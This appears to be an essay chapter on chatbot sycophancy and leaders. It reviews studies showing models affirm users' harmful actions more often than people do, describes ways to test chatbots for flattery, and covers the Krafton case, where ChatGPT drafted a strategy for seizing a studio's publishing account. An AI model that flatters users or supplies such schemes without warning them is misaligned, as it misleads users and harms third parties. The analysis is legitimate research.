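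The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, and this assumption matters most for a leader. A chief executive who reads the accounts or talks to her finance director gets evidence that the chatbot did not select. If she stops, her situation becomes more like the simulated user's.

The adviser in the simulation need not be a machine. Chandra and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to yes-men, citing Prendergast. A courtier who brings a ruler one true report a day, always the one that best suits the ruler, could produce the same result.

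### Being told that one was right

The largest set of experiments on how agreement affects people's judgement of their own conduct comes from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 language models with people. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people on Reddit or professional columnists had answered.
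- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements describing actions that could do harm, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the counts in an earlier version of the study show a larger relative difference. In that version, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people endorsed the asker's action in 39% of the advice answers that took a clear side, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, or 87% on average. The models therefore endorsed the action more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points, whereas "49% more often" would literally mean about one and a half times as often.

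The results for the other two collections were 51% and 47%, and the three average about 49. The headline figure therefore appears to be an average gap in percentage points, but it combines different kinds of measurement. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned. The figure for harmful actions is the models' own rate, with no human answers for comparison.

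The advice questions give the fairest comparison, but the researchers excluded answers that took no clear side, which were most of them. With those answers included, the preprint's counts show that the models explicitly endorsed the action in about 25% of their answers and humans in about 12% of theirs. This narrows the gap to 13 points, but the models still endorsed the action about twice as often. The team ran the tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model was GPT-5.

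Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had found at fault in a dispute. In one dispute, a guest announces a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who has recently had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

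The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

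Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, do something to improve matters or change one's behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, in which three quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an affirming one.

A friendlier tone made no difference to these effects. The same flattering reply also moved participants' judgement about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the supposed human more. A machine's flattery is therefore not weaker merely because people know it comes from a machine.

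Participants also rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the adviser somewhat more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

The experiments had no neutral condition, a serious limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the live chat, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference in results could come from the first chatbot raising people's conviction, the second lowering it, or both. The researchers say participants often took neutral replies as approval, which explains the design but does not separate the two effects.

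### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings. Others depended on preferences, such as how to split savings between a safe account and shares, or how much money to give a stranger.

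Participants first reported which option they leaned toward. For the gift, they could lean toward sending little or nothing, or toward sending a substantial amount. Each person then made some decisions straight away, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a chatbot with extra instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations averaged three minutes and about nine messages.

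The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given argument when the argument supported that leaning. If participants had taken what it said at face value, the chat should have moved those with opposite leanings further apart.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups' average choices by about a fifth. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary), and the ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22. Both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The estimated effect was toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only ten. The groups moved apart by a marginally significant amount in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee.

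A chatbot that makes people's choices more alike has not necessarily helped them. Two people who give different amounts to a stranger, for example, may both be acting on their own values. The tasks with correct answers provide better evidence of benefit, and on those the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident in their final choices, including choices with no correct answer, where nobody can say whether the extra confidence was justified.

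Before seeing these results, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82% expected it to push people further apart. Only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before asking for their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

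The results do not mean that sycophancy is harmless. When extra instructions made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%, and nearly all the convergence disappeared. The gap between the groups' choices was then only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot also widened the gap in how sure the two groups were of their initial leanings, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat.

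Conlon and Schwardmann think information explains the convergence. A chatbot that mostly supports the user may still mention a fact or an objection she had missed. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave more opposing arguments. For tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. These are correlations within the experiment, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

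They also offer a theoretical model in which users expect some slant and correct for it. A user who expects the right amount can recover the information behind the slanted advice. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than she expects, she corrects too little. The outcome in the opening example likewise depends on the leader's estimate of *s*, but in this model the user can recover more. The leader can't tell which approvals are sincere when her adviser only says yes or no, whereas a chatbot that shades a number or leaves in one objection gives the user more information.

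To find out whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages for the 30 tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after the start of 2024. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it does not show how the models behave later in a conversation or when given a profile of the user.

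### Why the results differ

The studies can seem to contradict each other, but they asked different questions:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Default chatbot with a random list of examples | Far fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose instead of falling |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming replies with disapproving ones | More conviction, less willingness to repair |
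| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot with no chatbot | Choices moved closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot | No clear change in choices, but confidence moved apart |

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, with no group that went without one, they would have found that the more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and could have reported that sycophancy drives people to extremes. All three experiments are consistent with more sycophantic advice being worse than less sycophantic advice. They differ on whether a typical chatbot is worse than no chatbot, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

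Cheng and colleagues measured conviction and intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured choices. A person can become surer of a decision without changing it, as people did with the more sycophantic chatbot. The extra certainty may do no harm when the decision is made but make the person slower to reverse it later.

The type of decision probably matters too. A model can add more to a tax problem, where it can do the calculation, than to a quarrel, where it has only one person's account. In a quarrel, the user most needs the other person's point of view, which the affirming chatbot in the live experiment brought up in fewer than 10% of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but the moral decisions they studied were mostly about sharing money with strangers or supporting a policy, and none asked people to judge something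 they had already done. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is at stake.

The studies also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Participants preferred the affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's they found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The simplest explanation is that people prefer support to condemnation but gain little from extra support once an adviser is on their side. If so, companies have little reason to make their models frank or much more flattering.

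Chandra and colleagues' simulation concerns rare outcomes, so chatbots could still benefit people on average. If a chatbot slightly improves most people's decisions and leads one in a thousand into a confident delusion, an experiment with 1,500 people and three-minute chats will detect the improvement and almost certainly miss the delusion. For a leader with power over many people, the rare outcome may matter more than the average.

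### From online participants to leaders

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the American public, recruited online and paid a few dollars. The experiment in which people chatted live about a real conflict comes closest to a leader's position, because those participants had a stake in being right. A chief executive who is arguing with her finance director could describe the quarrel to a chatbot, be told that she behaved reasonably, and become less willing to make peace with the person most likely to warn her.

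The 30 economic tasks are further from her situation. Participants had formed their leanings a few minutes earlier and lost nothing by changing their minds. The chief executive has worked on her takeover for months, and the board knows it is her idea. She may resist opposing arguments that an online participant would accept, in which case the chatbot's one useful objection would do less good. But she also has expertise and staff, so she may need the chatbot's information less.

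Her experience with chatbots could help her. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap in choices by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that regular users have learned to discount flattery, though regular users also found the conversations more useful and may have paid more attention to them. Even if she learned to discount her assistant's flattery by the right amount before it had a profile of her, she will discount it too little if the profile makes the assistant more agreeable.

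The most direct evidence about leaders concerns flattery by people. In *Set Up for a Fall*, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern (2011) studied the chief executives of American companies. Those who received more flattery and more agreement with their opinions tended to be more overconfident about their strategic judgement and leadership. Overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly.

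These executives were not randomly assigned flatterers, so part of the link may run the other way, with overconfident leaders attracting flatterers or driving out critics. Experiments with chatbots make it more plausible that flattery itself contributes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves on several desirable traits. The participants were not executives, but the executives in the 2011 study were similarly overconfident in their own abilities.

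This overconfidence can keep a leader committed to a failing plan even if she responds rationally to bad news. Suppose the plan from the opening example goes ahead, and the first results are three times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good. If she correctly discounted her adviser's approval, her confidence falls from 74% to 49%, and she has good reason to reconsider. If she mistook him for a frank adviser, it falls from 96% to 89%, and she will probably carry on.

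## Whether a leader can tell that advice is flattering

A leader can discount flattery only if she notices it. In the earlier example, the chief executive became overconfident because she misjudged how readily her adviser approved bad plans, which is hard to judge for someone who is enjoying the approval.

### Why the person flattered notices last

In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Roos Vonk describes experiments in which some participants are flattered and others watch the same behaviour directed at somebody else. The onlookers tend to notice the flattery quickly, and most easily when a junior person flatters a senior one, because the junior's dependence suggests a motive. The people being flattered are less suspicious.

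Vonk's explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, so they have little reason to look closely at someone who helps them do it. Flatterers may not examine their own motives either, because much ingratiation is unconscious, and they may just feel that they get on well with the other person. A leader who watches for schemers could therefore miss an ambitious subordinate who sincerely believes the leader is brilliant.

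Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, add that onlookers don't get the pleasure of the compliment, so they are freer to suspect the flatterer. In thirteen studies with 4,612 participants, they found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often thought the leader naive, and tended to think the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. The chief executive's staff may well notice the head of strategy's flattery before she does, and may think less of her if she rewards it, without telling her.

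### Flattery that works after the target has seen through it

Noticing flattery doesn't fully protect against it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, showed people a department store leaflet that praised their taste in fashion. Participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

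HKUST (2010) describes three of the experiments. In one, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store and others had as long as they liked. The rushed group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. In another, participants chose between coupons for the flattering store and for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta think that people consciously correct for flattery, but that the correction comes to mind less easily later, while the pleasant impression lasts. In the third experiment, bad news about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their gut reaction.

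Choosing a coupon matters far less than deciding on a takeover, and a chief executive will take more than five seconds to decide. The three-day delay is closer to her situation, since she may hear the advice on Monday and face the board on Thursday. Chan and Sengupta also found that people were less susceptible to flattery after writing about one of their own good qualities, and more susceptible after writing about something they wanted to change in themselves, which suggests that a leader may be easiest to flatter just after a failure.

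### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery also works when it comes from a computer. Forty-one people each worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or plain feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew it was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better than those who received plain feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects.

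The experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference between sincere and insincere praise. *Sincere praise and flattery*, a later experiment that used an on-screen face, did find a difference. Participants could tell the two apart and were happier with sincere praise, but flattery still pleased them more than the control condition did.

Familiarity with computers may not help. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites a follow-up in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. The computers in these early studies also gave stock compliments. A modern chatbot can praise the argument a chief executive has just made, which is harder to dismiss as automatic.

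### Telling a sycophantic chatbot from a candid one

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices solved technical problems using two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one much less so. Half said they noticed no difference. Others noticed one but put it down to the task or to how they had phrased their questions. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

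People may also like a candid chatbot less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. Participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for the default version and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. Participants also found the accuracy-first version the least respectful of the four.

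They did not rate the default version significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. But in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

The experiment doesn't prove that people can't detect sycophancy. Each participant used only one version, the subjects had no correct answer, and the ratings measured approval rather than detection. The accuracy-first version may also have been rated lower for its colder tone, because the experiment could not separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. But a leader who picks an assistant because she trusts it and enjoys using it would be relying on much the same judgments.

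### Agreement without praise

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated tone from agreement. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either argued only the user's side or gave both sides throughout. Each kind came in a version that praised the user and a version with a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

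| | With praise | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the user's side | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Gave both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

When a chatbot praised participants as well as agreeing with them, its agreement seemed false, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". A chatbot that agreed in a neutral tone seemed more authentic than one that gave a balanced view. One man who had talked to the neutral chatbot thought it agreed with him because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

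Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot's agreement raises trust when its tone is neutral and lowers trust when it comes with praise. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on a statistical link between how authentic a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. But praise also increased trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person, so the experiment doesn't show which chatbot people trusted most overall.

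The experiment also shows that the signs of agreement can be faint. Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to adjust its opinions to theirs. The chatbot that argued only their side averaged 4.58 out of 7, and the balanced one averaged 4.01.

The Social Sycophancy Scale points the same way. Rehani and colleagues built it to measure how sycophantic a chatbot appears in conversations that have no right answer, such as those about moral dilemmas. A reader goes through a transcript and rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which fall into three groups. In two studies with nearly 300 readers each, the groups were related to trust in different ways:

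| Part of the scale | Example of a statement | Correlation with trust in each study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Questioned A's assumptions" (scored in reverse) | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Appeared eager to please A" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed to grovel and more if it seemed enthusiastic. Uncritical agreement did not affect their trust, although it is the fault most likely to lead to a bad decision.

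The scale measures how sycophantic a chatbot appears to be, so a chatbot that rightly supports a good plan will score high on uncritical agreement. One that subtly slants a forecast may score low if it also questions a minor assumption. The raters were also onlookers, who tend to be more suspicious of flattery than the person receiving it, so the chief executive might rate her own conversations as less sycophantic.

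### The signs that expose a courtier

A leader who suspects a human adviser of flattery can consider his motives. For example, a chief executive who knows that her head of strategy owes her his job and wants to keep it can discount his opinion most where his career is at stake. She cannot do this with a chatbot, which has no career. Its developer has a commercial interest in pleasing customers, but that interest applies to every answer, so it does not help her tell which ones to doubt.

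Human advisers also have rivals who can expose their flattery. If the head of strategy leaves an estimate out of his slides, a colleague who wants his job has a good reason to mention it to the leader. Nobody competes with a chatbot for the leader's favour, and her colleagues usually don't see what it told her.

A leader can also ask whether her head of strategy has ever opposed a plan she liked. This is more useful than checking whether his advice turned out well, since a rational sycophant can be right nearly every time. She could search her old chats with an AI adviser for similar opposition, but the developer may have replaced the model since then, and a new version can respond differently to the same cues.

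Users' impressions of such changes are not very reliable. One user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) said that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May were too agreeable, but the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew was also an April release. The user may have been thinking of the version that OpenAI restored, but a leader relying on memory could make this kind of mistake.

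### Asking again with the opposite view

A chatbot has one great advantage over the courtier for anyone who wants to check its advice. It can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering the previous attempts. This makes a reversed-view test practical:

1. Write out the facts of the plan once, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Add one sentence saying that the asker favours the plan. In a second version, say that the asker opposes it.
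3. Decide in advance what counts as an endorsement.
4. Run each version many times, always in a new conversation with memory switched off.
5. Compare how often the chatbot endorses the plan.

Suppose an AI adviser endorses a plan in 80 of 100 runs when the asker favours it and in 35 of 100 when the asker opposes it. The gap of 45 percentage points measures how far its verdict shifts toward the asker's view. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten runs of each, the margin would be about 39 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence.

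A third version that states no view shows how much her support and her opposition each change the result. If the chatbot endorses the plan in 50 of those 100 runs, her support adds 30 points and her opposition takes away 15. She also learns that its answers are evenly split when she gives no opinion, which she could not have guessed from one confident reply.

Reading the answers can be as valuable as counting them. A leader can't tell from the transcript of her own conversation which warnings the chatbot left out, but its answers to a user who claims to oppose the plan probably include some of them.

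Nobody can test a human adviser this way, because the adviser remembers being asked before. The experiments on directive leadership avoided this problem by using different groups of people, so they show how people respond on average but not how much a particular adviser changes his advice to suit the leader.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a similar test on chatbots, using two versions of each opening message, one for each leaning. Their ordinary chatbot leaned toward arguments that suited the user by 29 points. The lean grew to 59 points when they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, so the measure detects a deliberate change. But the ordinary chatbot still brought people's choices closer together, so advice that leans toward the user does not necessarily do harm.

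Naveed and Fain switched which side told the story, rather than switching the opinion. They gave their models 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often a model cleared both tellers of blame. The default version did so in 25% of conflicts, the most sycophantic version in 63% and the accuracy-first version in 19%. Some of these verdicts could be fair, because sometimes nobody is at fault, so the difference between versions is stronger evidence of sycophancy than any single figure.

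*User Detection and Response Patterns* describes users who devised their own tests of ChatGPT, such as posing as another person, changing how they framed a question, and "suggesting weak business logic or problematic ideas" to see whether it objected. The last test measures how readily the chatbot approves a bad plan, which a reversed-view test does not. The chief executive could propose 20 plans that she knows are bad, presenting each as her own idea. If the chatbot approved 16 of them, its approval of her real plan should barely raise her confidence. She should avoid famous failures, which it might recognise, and remember that subtly bad plans are harder to catch than obvious ones.

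A leader can also show her chat transcripts to someone with no stake in the compliments. A chat log records every word, including the phrases that revealed the leader's own opinion, whereas for Kennedy's State Department meeting on the Bay of Pigs, historians have a general's notes, written up a month later. Software can do some of the reading. When Rehani and colleagues had three AI models apply their scale to 838 conversations, all three clearly separated the chatbots told to flatter from those told to challenge the user. Those were extreme cases, and ordinary advice will be harder to sort.

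### What a reversed-view test misses

A chatbot can have a gap of zero and still give bad advice, for example if it endorses a disastrous plan in 80 of 100 runs whichever view it hears. The result also depends on how the asker states her view, since a model whose answer doesn't change with "right?" may change it with "I've settled on". Even a large gap may be partly legitimate if her view is itself evidence, as it would be if she said she had toured the competitor's plants.

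Most tests stop at the first reply, but a leader can argue back. When models changed their answers in Naveed and Fain's test with the persistent simulated user, they often did so early, but sometimes only after further challenges. A chief executive who tends to push until she gets a yes should include her usual objections in the test.

Flattery is hardest for a leader to detect when the model already has information about her views. Suppose an assistant with a profile of the chief executive endorses her plan in 78 of 100 runs when she claims to favour it and in 70 when she claims to oppose it. This small gap does not rule out flattery. If the same model endorses the plan in only 50 runs without the profile or a stated view, its answers may depend mostly on the profile and little on what she typed.

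A leader can check whether advice is flattering by running the test from a blank account, with her name and her company's name removed, and comparing the answers. But a profile can also contain facts that should change the advice, such as how much the company owes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* warns that tests which describe the user this way can mistake personalisation for sycophancy. She could therefore keep the relevant facts in both versions and remove only the signs of what she wants.

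A president or prime minister may not be able to remove those signs. Her speeches could be in the model's training data, and a question about a particular treaty or border might identify her even without her name. The model could then favor her known position in every version of the test, including the neutral one, so the gap between the answers would not reveal the bias.

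## What happens when a leader can go around human objections

A leader who knows that her advisers object isn't being misled by flattery, but she may want help from someone who won't object. Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, was in this position in June 2025. A senior colleague had warned him that dismissing three executives would not get Krafton out of a large payment, and he took the problem to ChatGPT. The dispute went to trial, so the public record of who advised what is unusually full.

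### Krafton's attempt to avoid a payment

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, her ruling of 16 March 2026 for the Delaware Court of Chancery, Will (2026) traces the dispute to Krafton's 2021 purchase of Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica. Krafton paid $500 million immediately and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, which is due only if the business sells enough after the purchase.

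Krafton would owe nothing extra on the studio's first $69.8 million of revenue. It would owe $3.12 for every dollar above that, up to a limit of $250 million, which it would reach at revenue of about $150 million. Each additional sale in that range would cost Krafton money, and it could save a great deal by delaying a game until the earnout period had ended. The contract protected the sellers against this by leaving the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations and launch dates for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

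In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast the earnout if the studio released Subnautica 2 that August in early access, where players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. They expected Krafton to owe $191.8 million, or as much as $242.2 million if the game sold especially well. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Kim, who had led the purchase, told Cleveland that he would have to answer for the fall in the studio's book value, and he feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

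People at Krafton disagreed about whether the game was ready. Some executives thought it had too little content, while the company's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Thiago Oliveira, an employee who worked with the studio, told a colleague he was beginning to suspect that people were looking for excuses not to pay.

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that the earnout would very probably come due even if he dismissed the three executives for misconduct. She wrote that dismissing them would do little except punish them and could bring a lawsuit and harm Krafton's reputation.

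Kim asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He passed this on to Park and complained that under such a contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". He asked her to contact the Legal Department, and she sent him the clause that gave the three executives control.

He went on consulting the chatbot. At its suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Its summary recommended that Krafton:

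- tell fans repeatedly that it was protecting the game's quality
- lock down the studio's publishing rights and its access to the code
- write legal memorandums, log all communications and seek outside advice
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and prepare to replace those who left
- combine legal and financial pressure with softer offers, so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

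Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's website that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also took over the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, so that the studio could not release anything. Its lawyers sent the founders a list of demands.

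By late June the negotiations had stalled. Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations, told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

### The ruling and the settlement

The studio's former shareholders sued nine days later. By the trial in November, Krafton had dropped its original reason and argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they now worked on games, and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data.

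Will found both arguments to be pretexts. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for more than a year and had supported them. The downloads were wrong, but the executives had been trying to protect the studio's work from a takeover and later returned the files. Will restored Gill as chief executive with control over the release, and gave the sellers 258 more days to earn their money. She left damages to a second phase of the case.

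That phase never reached a judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026) reports that within days of the ruling, the developers accused Krafton of defying it by leaking a release date to the press. The game came out in May 2026. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that it sold more than four million copies, enough to trigger the earnout. Krafton's forecasters had thought about 1.67 million would be enough. The sales don't prove that the game was ready the previous August, because the studio had nine more months to work on it.

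The two sides settled on 1 July 2026 and dropped all their claims. Krafton will pay bonuses to everyone at the studio in three annual instalments, and Gill has left again. He told Bloomberg that the team would receive significantly more than the original deal promised. Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to the Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). Kim's plan led to the lawsuit Park had predicted and, if Gill is right, cost Krafton more than paying on time would have.

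### Was Kim misled?

One reading of the case is that a flattering adviser led Kim into a costly mistake. He set up a task force at ChatGPT's suggestion, and his company carried out most of a plan that ChatGPT wrote. The plan also made some drastic steps sound like ordinary management. It listed locking the studio out of its own publishing account under "Securing Control Points", although the contract gave control over launches to the people Krafton was locking out.

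Kim wrote to Park that "now" ChatGPT "starts to answer" that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, which suggests that its earlier answers had been more encouraging. If so, they may have helped convince him that there was a way out. Nobody can check, because he deleted that conversation.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that ChatGPT was compliant rather than flattering and gave a plan to a man who had already rejected good advice. The most important question was whether Krafton could avoid the payment, and the chatbot's known answer was unwelcome and agreed with Park's. Kim's complaint about being dragged around shows that he understood it. He had also begun to consider dismissing the executives before Park's warning of 2 June. He then stopped asking whether he could cancel the earnout and asked how to fight over it.

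*Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary by the American law firm Sidley, gives a similar account of the exchange. The chatbot said cancelling would be difficult, but still supplied a strategy for doing so "as requested".

Under the rule Botas and colleagues applied to instructions, compliance can still be sycophantic if the model should have questioned the request. Kim wanted to save money and avoid looking weak, and the plan served neither aim. A good adviser would have told him, at the top of the first page, that seizing the publishing account would probably breach the contract. The court quoted only the plan's summary, which recommends preparing for a legal fight but doesn't mention that Krafton might lose it. If the rest of the plan didn't warn him either, it was bad advice.

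The chatbot may not have made much difference to the outcome. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive who opened ChatGPT instead of calling his lawyers, but Kim testified that he talked to his legal, finance and public relations teams and also used ChatGPT "to get faster answers", much as he would use Google, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*.

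The court's account supports him on this point. On 4 June Yoon circulated his own plan, with a draft announcement to fans, and two days later the Legal Department was circulating a draft of its letter to the founders. Yoon also proposed the final takeover. Kim had willing human helpers and could probably have reached the same result with their help, though perhaps more slowly.

### What has become cheaper

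A leader who wants to get around an objection has always been able to look for a more agreeable adviser. The chatbot changes what this costs:

| | Human yes-man | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A salary, and usually promotion or favour | A subscription |
| Availability | Has other work, and notices repeated questions | Answers at any hour, as often as she likes |
| Privacy | Knows the plan and may remember it for years | Keeps the plan from colleagues, but leaves a written record with a company |
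| Refusal | Can refuse on grounds of conscience or law | Refuses some requests, under rules its developer sets |
| Resignation | Can leave, perhaps publicly | Cannot leave |
| Leaks | Can warn the people affected | Does not normally contact anyone |

Saving money is the least important benefit for somebody like Kim, who already employed lawyers and strategists. He also saved time and avoided owing anybody a favour, whereas a courtier who helps a ruler with a doubtful scheme expects something in return.

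Leaders can also now repeat a question with almost no effort. Suppose a chatbot gives an accurate, discouraging answer nine times out of ten. A leader who asks once will probably get that answer. If she asks ten times, in separate conversations, she has a 65% chance of getting at least one encouraging answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if she asks 30 times, she has a 96% chance. Kim told the court that he asked ChatGPT "dozens" of questions every day about Krafton's business in general. Park would complain if an executive asked the same question 30 times.

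This lets a leader go around an objection without noticing. She may sincerely think she is checking Park's opinion. But if she stops at the first answer she likes, the result depends more on how many times she asked than on whether the answer is right.

Human helpers can resist in ways that a chatbot can't, and a few people in this case did. Oliveira messaged Gill on LinkedIn, telling him that Kim had no intention of returning the Steam account. Key studio staff quit after the takeover, and Will listed their departure among the harms that restoring Gill might repair.

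Other people did not use the power they had. Park had given the best advice, yet she was still on the studio's board when it decided to block the game's release. Dean Rusk and Arthur Schlesinger also opposed the Bay of Pigs landing, then helped it along. A leader who replaces such advisers with a chatbot loses less dissent than one might think, but she no longer has to worry about who might talk, and that worry can make a leader hesitate before she starts.

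Developers could try to make a chatbot refuse some of these requests, but the rule would be hard to define. Most people who ask for a strategy in a contract dispute have done nothing wrong. Gill could reasonably have asked ChatGPT how to keep control of his studio, and a rule against helping in such disputes would have blocked his request too.

Kim also needed people to take over the Steam account, send the letters and run the studio after the dismissals, so a number of employees knew what was happening. This check may weaken as companies give more of this work to AI. The month before the trial, Krafton announced an "AI-first" strategy. PC Gamer reports that it includes about $70 million for computing equipment, partly to support AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice.

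### The chats as evidence

Kim may have thought of his conversations with ChatGPT as private. When reporters asked about the allegation that he had consulted it on the earnout, Krafton denied it, but court transcripts released the next day showed that he had. He had deleted at least two of these conversations, including the one about the no-deal scenario. He said he did so because OpenAI might use confidential company information to train its models.

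The advice appeared in the ruling despite the deletions, because Kim had told Park about ChatGPT's first answer in a workplace message and had shared the no-deal strategy with Yoon. The court quoted from both.

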